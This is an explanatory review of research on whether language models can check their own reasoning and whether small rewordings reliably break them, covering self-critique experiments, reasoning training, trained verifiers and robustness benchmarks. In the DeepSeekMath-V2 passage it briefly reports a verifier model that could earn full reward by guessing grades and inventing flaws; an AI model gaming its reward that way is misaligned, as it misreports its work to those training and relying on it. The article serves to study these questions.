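# Can language models reliably check their own reasoning, and will small changes always fool them?

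## The two claims and what they mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek train these models on very large collections of writing, and people now use them to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. The models also make mistakes, including on questions a child could answer. Since about 2023, researchers have argued over what these mistakes mean, and in particular over two claims. The first is that a language model cannot reliably tell whether its own reasoning is right. The second is that some trivial change to a question, such as a new name or a reordered clause, will always make the model fail. Those who reject the claims accept that models make mistakes, but argue that the errors are a matter of degree and become rarer as models grow, as developers train them to reason, and as users give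 them more time to answer.

Much of the disagreement arises because "check", "small change" and "cannot" each have several meanings in this literature. A result that settles the question for one meaning often leaves it open for another.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The answer consists of the tokens added before the process stops. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes reasoning in these models as repeated next-token prediction. The draw is usually random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. An early mistake also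 stays in the sequence and influences every token after it.

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is, so a model that must answer at once cannot do more computation for a harder problem. In 2022 researchers found that models did better at arithmetic and logic when the prompt asked them to write out intermediate steps, for instance with the words "think step by step". This intermediate text is called the chain of thought. A longer chain means more computation before the answer, and the model can use the partial results it has written when it produces later tokens. Anand and colleagues warn that the chain may still contain inconsistencies and invented justifications, since the model predicts it the same way it predicts any other text.

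Reasoning training makes the habit permanent. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the training software sampled 16 attempts and rewarded those with the correct final answer (and the required format). It then adjusted the model to make attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each attempt's weight was its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen attempts were right, and only correctness counted, each right one would get a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. During training, the chains grew longer, and single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

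Test-time compute is the computation a model spends while answering. A user can increase it with a longer chain, or with several attempts and a rule for choosing among them. The simplest rule takes the most common final answer, and it raised DeepSeek's AIME score to 86.7%. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe sampling and selecting as generating candidates and then testing them, and reasoning training as moving some of that testing into the generator. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether a model trained against a checker acquires a checker of its own.

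### Four things called self-checking

The simplest kind of self-checking is review of a finished answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used three prompts: the model answers, reviews its answer, then answers again using the review. They called this intrinsic self-correction when nothing outside the model signals that an error exists. Some earlier experiments did not meet this condition because they stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so the model did not have to judge for itself whether its answer was right. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of such experiments, added that the first answer must be the best the model can give. Otherwise the later prompts may improve the answer only by supplying instructions that the first prompt left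 out.

Backtracking happens inside one chain of thought, before the model gives an answer. DeepSeek published an example in which a model solving an equation with nested square roots wrote "wait" and restarted its derivation. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) divides such episodes into rethinking, where the model changes its approach, and rechecking, where it recomputes a result it already has, and finds that rechecking is frequent across models and datasets. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that words like "wait" should not be taken at face value, because an "aha" is one more token and the only difference at the model's next step is that the text now contains it. They also report that models trained on maze problems with search records from other mazes did as well as, or better than, models trained with the correct records. This is good evidence that a chain can help without meaning what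 a reader takes it to mean, but weaker evidence about what a large general model does when it writes "wait". The useful test there is whether the model repairs errors already in its chain more often than it spoils correct steps.

Developers can also train a verifier from the same model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a model to find the flaws and predict the grade. The model could earn full reward by guessing the grade and inventing flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. They then trained the verifier to write proofs, with most of the reward for the proof and about a quarter for assessing it accurately. Before this last step, the proof-writing model tended to declare its proof correct when prompted to write and judge it in one response, even where the separate verifier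 easily found faults. Afterwards, a single model wrote and checked proofs. Trained verification therefore worked in a system where prompted review had failed. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports much more accurate verification after similar training, even in small models.

Finally, "self-checking" can refer to calling an outside tool. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as the usual ones. The model may decide when to call the tool, but the result doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

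The sceptics deny that language models can review a finished answer on their own. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) states that language models cannot do planning or self-verification "by themselves". The phrase leaves room for outside tools, which the paper's own proposal relies on. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) also relies on an outside tool, comparing self-critique with a sound verifier in planning and puzzle experiments. The sceptics' main point about backtracking is that its wording proves nothing.

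A sceptic could accept Shao and colleagues' result with a trained verifier without inconsistency. The 2024 paper says there is no reason in advance to expect even roughly relevant critiques from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct material, and Shao and colleagues trained on something very like corrections. Kamoi and colleagues had made a similar distinction in mid-2024, when they found no convincing success for prompted feedback on general tasks but some for large-scale fine-tuning. How far such training helps beyond the kind of problem it used remains in dispute.

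### Ordinary changes and chosen changes

In this debate, a small change is an edit that leaves a question just as easy for a person. It matters how someone arrives at the edit. An ordinary change is made without regard to the model, as when a teacher swaps the names in a word problem or a customer reorders the parts of a request. A chosen change is one that someone finds by trying different edits until the model fails.

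The distinction corresponds to two measures of robustness. Average robustness is the share of ordinary changes under which the model still answers correctly. A model is robust in the worst case only if it answers correctly under every permitted change. Suppose a question has a thousand fair rewordings and a model fails on one. Its average robustness on that question is 99.9%, but it is not robust in the worst case. A user who tries ten of the rewordings at random has about a 1% chance of hitting the one that fails, while a program that tries them all is certain to find it.

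The rewording claim is about the worst case. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, stated it most boldly in the August 2024 keynote presented in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. According to Metacast's transcript, he said that for any model and any query that seems to work, some equivalent phrasing will break it. A falling failure rate under ordinary changes does not refute that. Refuting it would take a model for which a search for such phrasings finds none, and even that result would show only that the search found none within its budget.

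Some tests fall between making ordinary changes and searching for changes that fool a particular model. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of easy questions using ordinary-looking changes (renaming entities, reordering clauses or altering a picture) that kept the logic the same but sometimes changed the answer. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed on it in trials. They then scored 18 models, 16 of which were released after the collection was finished. For those 16, the variants are neither a random sample of rewordings nor the result of a search aimed at them. Their scores are probably lower than purely ordinary changes would give, and higher than a search against each model would give.

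### What counts as failing

Since a model draws its tokens at random, even "the model fails on this question" needs a definition. The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Yao and colleagues, in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises as k grows, and pass^k falls.)

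*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) explains that if each attempt at a question independently succeeds with probability p, then pass^k for that question is p^k. With p = 0.99 and k = 16, this gives 0.99^16, or about 0.85. A model that is wrong once in a hundred attempts will therefore make at least one error in about one in seven runs of 16 attempts.

That calculation assumes the errors are spread evenly, and they may not be. For example, one model might have a 1% chance of error on each of a hundred questions, while another always gets ninety-nine of them right and the hundredth wrong. Both have a pass@1 of 99%, but averaged over the questions, pass^16 is about 85% for the first and 99% for the second. A second attempt might correct the first model's errors, but not the second's, because it gets the same question wrong every time.

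Kelly and colleagues' main measure, family pass^4, also requires sixteen successes, but over four versions of a question with four attempts at each. A low score can come from random slips or from one version that the model never handles. They also report the score for repeated attempts at a single version, and only that score helps separate the two causes. Chollet's "break" doesn't distinguish these causes either, and it doesn't specify how large a drop counts. Few people would say that a rewording breaks a model if it lowers the model's score from 99% to 97%.

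### How much "cannot" covers

Either claim can be about existing models, any larger or better-trained model of the same kind, or every machine anyone could build.

| Scope | Checking | Small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Present models | No model in use reliably judges its own reasoning. | For every model in use, each question it answers has some small change that makes it fail. |
| Any scaled-up model of this kind | More size, data, reasoning training and test-time compute will never produce a model that does. | More of the same will never produce a model without such changes. |
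| Any possible machine | No machine of any design can do it. | Every machine of any design has such changes. |

Each row of the table implies the row above it, so a mathematical proof about all machines would also settle the question for present models. Measurements of present models, however bad the results, prove nothing about later ones. But a single existing model that reliably checked its own reasoning would refute every version of the checking claim.

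People often offer evidence for one row as if it supported another. Huang and colleagues limit their finding to models of 2023 with the "yet" in their title. Kambhampati and colleagues write "cannot" in the LLM-Modulo paper, but part of their support is specific to GPT-4: only about 12% of its plans would run without error and reach the goal. They also make a more general argument, that a system taking constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning. Their example is deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements, for which no procedure is certain to finish with a yes or a no. But that difficulty applies to every machine, including sound verifiers. The part of the argument specific to language models is the fixed time per token, and a chain of thought loosens that limit by letting the model use more tokens.

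Song, Han and Goodman (2026) make the same slide in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey that classes some failures as fundamental, meaning usually intrinsic to the architecture. They trace the remaining weaknesses on questions about what other people believe partly to that architecture. They also report that GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests, while the later o1-mini solves many of them, though small alterations can still make it fail. The two are models of the same broad kind, so the architecture alone cannot explain the failures that went away. A trend across models is more relevant. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain found in two model families that a correct answer appeared among eight attempts far more often than the model could pick it out, and that the gap widened with capability. If that trend continued, it would support the sceptics' middle row, although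 two families tested on 86 competition problems are a weak basis for a forecast.

Optimists also draw broader conclusions than their evidence supports. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. This shows that a model can produce a long and correct argument, but not how often the same model can tell its correct arguments from its faulty ones, or whether rewording an easier question could make it fail. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses an earlier negative result from Apple as the product of a training quirk in models now obsolete. If Bubeck is right, his explanation refutes a claim about one generation of models but does not affect arguments about all machines.

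The most general arguments, if sound, would apply to every possible machine, so they would not be a specific criticism of language models or a reason to prefer another design. People also misjudge their own reasoning and make mistakes because of how a question is worded.

### How the claims are connected

A model that could check itself would catch many of the errors that small changes cause. Suppose that 5% of ordinary rewordings lead a model to a wrong answer, and that its review catches nine in ten wrong answers. Only 0.5% of rewordings then end in a wrong answer that the model lets stand. (Catching an error is still not repairing it, and a review that also throws out good answers may cost more than it saves.)

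The arithmetic assumes that the review catches these errors as often as it catches others, but there is reason to doubt this. If an irrelevant sentence leads a model to count the wrong objects, the sentence is still there when the model rereads the question, and the model may well make the same count and approve it. The share of errors caught could then fall from nine in ten to zero on the questions where the check matters most. Someone searching for changes that fool the model would look for these cases, since an edit now has to cause a wrong answer that the review also misses. An outside checker, such as a proof checker, is less exposed because it never reads the original wording. However, a person or program must first translate the question into formal terms, and a misleading phrase can cause an error in that translation.

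However, neither claim implies the other. Small changes would never fool a model that answered every version of every question correctly, but that model could not check its own reasoning if it replied at random when asked whether an answer was right. Existing models show a mild form of this problem. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that even advanced reasoning models that produce good solutions often struggle to assess them without a known answer for comparison.

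Conversely, a model might fail on some version of every question but recognise each failure and report the difficulty instead of giving a wrong answer. Such a model would be breakable in Chollet's sense and still a good judge of its own work. Shao and colleagues saw something similar on competition problems that their system did not fully solve. It typically identified the genuine faults in its own proofs.

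## The case that models cannot check their own reasoning

In 2023 many researchers hoped that a model which often answered wrongly could still find its own mistakes, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues Kaya Stechly and Karthik Valmeekam made the most carefully worked-out case against self-checking, arguing that this hope had no basis.

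### Why checking might not be easier

For an algorithm, checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Graph colouring, for example, means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two joined points share one. One graph that Stechly and colleagues used has 14 points, 17 connections and three permitted colours. There are 3^14, or about 4.8 million, ways to colour it, but checking a proposed colouring takes at most 17 comparisons, one for each connection. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid colouring for every large graph. Graph colouring is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

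The sceptics accept all this but deny that it applies to language models. Complexity theory counts the steps of a procedure, so it describes machines that carry out those steps. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that a language model instead performs "universal approximate retrieval". It rebuilds a probable text word by word from patterns in its training data, whereas a database returns a stored text exactly. On this view, a model given a graph produces something resembling a colouring, and a model given a colouring produces something resembling a verdict, without making the 17 comparisons in either case. Checking could even be the harder task if the training text contains few marked mistakes.

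Kambhampati also has an explanation for why so many people believed that models could check their own reasoning. A person who knows the answer and keeps prompting until the model produces it is doing the checking without noticing. Much of the early praise for self-critique also came from tasks such as improving essays, where no program can show that a criticism is mistaken.

The retrieval theory can be tested by renaming the objects and actions in planning problems. This leaves the logic unchanged, so it doesn't affect ordinary planning programs, but a model that solves problems by recalling similar ones should do worse. Kambhampati reports that GPT-4 solved about 30% of problems in Blocksworld, a standard test in which a robot hand must rearrange stacks of blocks, and that its score collapsed when the names were changed.

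### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested the argument on 100 examples of each of four kinds of problem: the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24; graph colouring; Blocksworld; and Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the usual words with misleading ones, so that "attack" means picking up a block. GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt asked it to criticise that answer. If it found fault, it tried again with the full history of attempts and criticisms in view, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4 as critic with a sound verifier, a program that never accepts a wrong answer. They varied how much feedback the model received from the verifier. In one version it received none, and GPT-4 just answered the original question afresh until an answer passed.

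| Problems solved | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Verifier replies only "wrong" | Verifier names first error | Verifier names all errors | 15 fresh attempts with verifier | 25 fresh attempts with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
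| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse on three of the four. To see why, the researchers used a larger set of proposed answers to measure the critic's rates of false acceptance (the share of wrong answers it passed) and false rejection (the share of right answers it rejected). They measured both with a plain request to check the answer and with a request to reason step by step first.

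| GPT-4's errors as a critic | False acceptance | False rejection | False acceptance, step by step | False rejection, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 10.7% | 60.2% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 7.6% | 23.9% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 3.2% | 72.8% |

Given a plain request, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. A correct first attempt was therefore unlikely to be accepted, and the loop usually ran out of rounds on a later, worse guess. GPT-4's overall accuracy as a colouring critic was 72.4%, but 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong, so a critic that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%.

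GPT-4's criticisms were worse than its verdicts. It often objected to a colouring by claiming that two points of the same colour were joined when they were not. Of 100 Blocksworld plans that contained an impossible move, it rejected 70 but gave the right reason for only 8. This is roughly what one would expect from the retrieval theory, since the output read like criticism but had little connection to the plan.

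The researchers concluded from the first table that the content of a critique hardly matters, and that most of the improvement comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier to pick a good one. That holds for three of the four problems, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above what 25 fresh attempts achieved, so GPT-4 evidently could use good criticism there. Fresh guesses also have limits. If each guess had an independent 16% chance of solving any given graph, 15 guesses would solve about 93% of the graphs. They solved 40%, because GPT-4 failed on some graphs almost every time.

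The step-by-step results in the appendix weaken the argument. The plain prompt for the Game of 24 gave GPT-4 no room to work out the sum before giving its value. When it could write out the arithmetic, it judged 98.8% of answers correctly, and the self-critique loop solved 32% of problems instead of 3%, close to the 38% solved with a sound verifier. Each check took 17 times as much text. GPT-4 could therefore check nearly all proposed solutions despite solving only one problem in twenty itself, so it did find checking easier than solving, a difference the argument had treated as irrelevant to language models. On graph colouring, where checking is just as mechanical, it still rejected most valid answers when it wrote out the steps, and the loop solved no problems.

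### Reviewing answers to ordinary questions

Huang and colleagues found a similar decline on more familiar material: GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems; CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, as earlier studies had done.

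| Accuracy (%) | Before review | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
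| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Stopping revision once an answer is correct can only raise a score, because the model keeps every right answer and gets another try at the wrong ones. The effect is large on a multiple-choice test. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong. Each question has five options, so two random guesses among the remaining options would fix half of those errors and raise the score to about 88%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so guessing could account for almost all of the apparent self-correction.

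Without that protection, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the problems and showed the same pattern when it changed one. Huang and colleagues suggest that a request for review is just more text that can lead the model away from its best answer. This effect was strong on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are designed to look plausible.

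The wording of the request probably explains part of this. GPT-3.5 was asked to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, repeated the CommonSenseQA test with a neutral request and with the randomness in the model's output set to zero. GPT-3.5's accuracy no longer collapsed, but its best improvement was from 75.92% to 76.49%, or seven more questions out of 1,221, which is weak support for the claim in the paper's title. Huang and colleagues had also tried neutral wordings. With one of them, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a percentage point on GSM8K, a single question in their sample of 200, while Llama-2 still lost 20 points after two reviews. These results suggest that review helped these models little, and did a lot of harm when the prompt was leading or the model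 was weak.

### The optimistic result of 2022

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), published a year before Huang and colleagues' paper, reported that models could verify their own answers. Its method for arithmetic problems works backwards. Suppose Ann has 10 apples, Ben has 8, and the question is how many more Ann has. The model produces several candidate answers, such as 18 and 2. For each candidate, the software adds the answer to the story as a fact, hides one of the original numbers and has the model work out the hidden number. If Ann's 10 is hidden, the answer 18 implies that she has 26 apples, which doesn't match the question, while the answer 2 correctly gives 10. The software repeats this several times for each number and chooses the candidate with the most matches. The method raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3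 on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%.

This doesn't contradict the later result. On arithmetic, Weng and colleagues gave the model a second problem whose solution was already printed in the question, then used ordinary software to compare the model's solution with the printed one, rather than asking the model whether its original answer was right. For other kinds of question, they asked the model several times whether the facts and the candidate answer were correct together, which raised the score on CommonSenseQA only from 77.4% to 77.8%. Both versions only select among answers the model has already given, so the model could not replace a good answer by writing a new one.

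The comparison also favored the method, because the 60.8% came from one attempt per question and the method used many. Taking the most common of several answers, with no checking, raised the same model's score to 78.0%, and adding backward verification raised it to 78.3%. Huang and colleagues found the same problem with a technique in which copies of a model debate one another. With nine responses from GPT-3.5, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a simple vote scored 88.2%. Many of the gains that researchers credited to self-checking in this period came from asking the model more than once.

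### Better instructions, same kind of model

All of these results come from models of 2022 to 2024, none of which had the reasoning training that later became standard. They therefore can't show how well the models of December 2026 check their work. But the sceptics used them to build a theory about language models in general, and a later experiment tests that theory without involving reasoning training.

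In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to Blocksworld with models from October 2024, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They did no further training and used no outside verifier. Their loop resembled the one Stechly and colleagues used, but they gave the critic much more specific instructions. For each move in the plan, the model had to find the rule for when that move is allowed, decide whether the conditions held, and write down the blocks' new positions.

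With these instructions and a majority vote over five critiques, Gemini's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. With a perfect checker instead of the critic, it scored 91.5%. A simpler version without the vote raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

The researchers then removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, testing Gemini on problems with up to seven blocks. The full instructions raised its score from 55.7% to 79.5%. A vague request to verify the plan, without the instruction to go through each move, raised it only from 56.1% to 57.5%. Gemini also went through far fewer rounds with the vague request, which suggests that it was accepting bad plans. An experimenter who had tried only the vague request would have concluded that Gemini could not check its own plans.

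Planning is a favourable case for self-checking because the prompt can state every rule. Bohnet and colleagues make this point themselves when they contrast their problems with those of Huang and colleagues. A model answering a question about everyday life has no similar list of rules to check its answer against.

### What the sceptics say about reasoning models

Since 2025, Kambhampati's group has written less about whether models can solve such problems and more about what their success means. In a 2025 position paper, they treat reasoning training as moving an outside program's tests into the model. A model can therefore get better at producing answers that would pass those tests without learning to check answers itself, and the group still calls using language models as verifiers problematic. It advises basing trust on a check of the solution by an outside program or a person, not on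 how convincing the reasoning looks.

Much of the evidence comes from the maze experiments in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod et al., 2025). The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its solution and a step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm finding it. Because the algorithm is known exactly, a program could check every step the trained models wrote. Models trained on solutions alone solved 10% of new mazes of the same type, while those also trained on the correct search records solved 79.9%. Models trained with records from other mazes solved 83.3%, even though they never wrote a valid search.

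Even with correct records, a model could write an invalid search and still give a correct solution. On mazes like those in training, 97.7% of correct solutions came with a valid search. In a separate test on harder mazes, that share fell to about half. Reinforcement learning did not reliably raise it. One model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another model, the share stayed at about 98%.

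Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that reasoning text may sometimes mean what it appears to mean, but that readers shouldn't rely on it. They also report a study in which people who saw a model's reasoning became more likely to accept its wrong answers. They speculate that the text works like an addition to the prompt. On this account, for a task T there is some extra text A, which need not make sense to a person, that makes the model solve T more often than it would if given T alone.

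*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between this one and the naive reading. On its account, reasoning text carries results forward but isn't a full record of the computation that produced them. Similarly, a program might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42, using each number to compute the next. The numbers are necessary to the calculation, but a reader can't tell from them how the program gets from one to another. It might even compute two at a time and write down only the second.

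That distinction matters for self-checking because a reader can check a written argument without knowing how it was produced, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing what its author was thinking. If a model's written steps poorly describe its internal workings, that is a serious problem for anyone who wants to understand the model, but it doesn't prevent the model, or anyone else, from finding an invalid step. The maze experiments show that a model can reach right answers through invalid steps, but they did not test whether it could recognise such steps on a second reading.

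### Does "retrieval" predict anything?

The weaker claim that these models had not yet learned to check their reasoning, or had not been told how, would explain most of the failures. We have reason to prefer the retrieval theory only if it predicts something that the weaker claim does not.

If a model checks plans by retrieval, it should do worse when the words are unfamiliar, whereas a model that lacks practice at checking should be about equally bad whatever the objects are called. GPT-4's performance fits the retrieval theory. Given a plain request, it rejected about 15% of valid plans in Blocksworld and 97% in Mystery Blocksworld, where only the words differ.

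Later models behaved differently. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiment, misleading words made it much harder for Gemini to find plans but left its self-critique about as useful as a perfect checker. Gemini solved 22.3% of the Mystery problems at the first attempt, against 49.8% with ordinary words. Self-critique raised the 22.3% to 37.8%, and a perfect checker raised it to 37.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that solving has since become less dependent on wording too. On 360 newly written planning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, and the older GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini did less well when every meaningful name was removed, but stayed competitive with the best planners.

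A defender could reply that newer models retrieve more abstract things, such as the procedure for testing a move against a rule. Kambhampati argues similarly that if a model improves after further training on planning problems, the training has turned planning into memory. But if retrieval is defined this broadly, the theory can accommodate any result, and it no longer supports the conclusion it was meant to support. A model that recalls the procedure for checking a colouring, and then writes out each of the 17 comparisons, is carrying out the steps that complexity theory counts, so checking is less work than solving for that model.

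The model lacks the certainty of a conventional program because its occasional errors add up over 17 comparisons, as they do over repeated attempts at a question.

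## The case that some small change will always break a model

Sceptics of self-checking base their theory on retrieval, and François Chollet's case against robustness starts from nearly the same idea. In his August 2024 keynote, he argued that for any model, every query that seems to work can be reworded in a way that a person would readily understand but that will make the model fail. If new names are enough to ruin an answer, he argued, the model was probably matching surface patterns and had not understood the question. He was answering people who see models' sensitivity to wording as good news. They say that if one phrasing fails and another works, the model can do more than its scores suggest, and users only need better prompts.

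### Familiarity and patches

Chollet's explanation is that a model's success depends entirely on how familiar a task is, however complex it is, so a model will fail even an easy task if its form is unfamiliar. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that a language model stores a large number of small solution programs and solves a puzzle by retrieving the one that fits, putting in the new values and running it. Building a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones is much harder, he said, and he thought the models could not do it.

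In one of his examples, ChatGPT answered for some months after its release that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. It was giving the answer to a trick question, common on the web, about one kilo of each.

Developers had fixed that example by the time of the talk. Chollet's explanation was that companies collect failed queries, pay people to write good answers and train the next version of the model on them. He estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 people did this work full time. He said each fix covers one query, so the failure returns when someone changes the names or the phrasing. He thought there had been almost no progress on the underlying weakness in five years.

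This account makes two testable predictions. A model should fail on rare versions of a task even when it succeeds on common versions that are equally hard, and training on a published question should not help much with a new variant of it.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

Chollet cited *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, for the first prediction. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the task is common in that text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if neither fact has any bearing on the solution.

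Their clearest test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2, but the decoding method is the same. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts. Chollet used this example but wrongly named 5 as a shift that works and 13 as one that fails. Other tasks gave similar results.

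| GPT-4's accuracy | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the first letters of words (common) or the second letters (rare) | 76% | 3% |
| Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (common), or by 7/5 and adding 31 (rare) | 33% | 0% |
| Sorting words alphabetically (common) or in reverse (rare) | 80% | 32% |
| Sorting numbers upwards or downwards (both common) | 82% | 80% |

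One could object that people also find reverse alphabetical order harder. The last row is a partial answer. Sorting in descending order is also a reversal, but writers mention it about as often as sorting in ascending order, and GPT-4 handled both about equally well.

Bayes' rule shows how the probability of an answer can affect whether a model gets it right. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other sentence and P(output) should not matter. But a model's estimates are imperfect. Suppose it estimates P(input | output) as 0.9 for a correct but odd sentence and 0.05 for a wrong but natural one, and the natural sentence is 100 times as probable as a piece of English. The wrong sentence then has the higher product, by a ratio of 5 to 0.9. When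 each letter was shifted 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words.

McCoy and colleagues claimed much less than Chollet. They wrote that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. They used plain prompts and expected step-by-step prompts to raise the scores. A year later they repeated part of the work on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gap between common and rare versions of the tasks had almost gone. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. The gap came back when they made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i". The model also still did better when the answer was likely, with accuracy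 on ciphers rising from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of Chollet's explanation. A score of 99.9% on a rare task means that performance doesn't depend on familiarity alone, and a gap that appears only on harder lists means that complexity also matters. The results fit better with the view that an unfamiliar form makes a task somewhat harder, which causes errors only when the task is already near the limit of what the model can do. Such errors may also have causes other than unfamiliarity. Song and colleagues treat inconsistency under minor variations as a separate type of failure. They attribute the effects of word order partly to the models' design, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, regardless of what the training text contained.

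### New names and numbers

The best-known experiment is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They took 100 questions from the school arithmetic test GSM8K and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. In a further test, they added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The table gives some of their results.

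| Accuracy (%) | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

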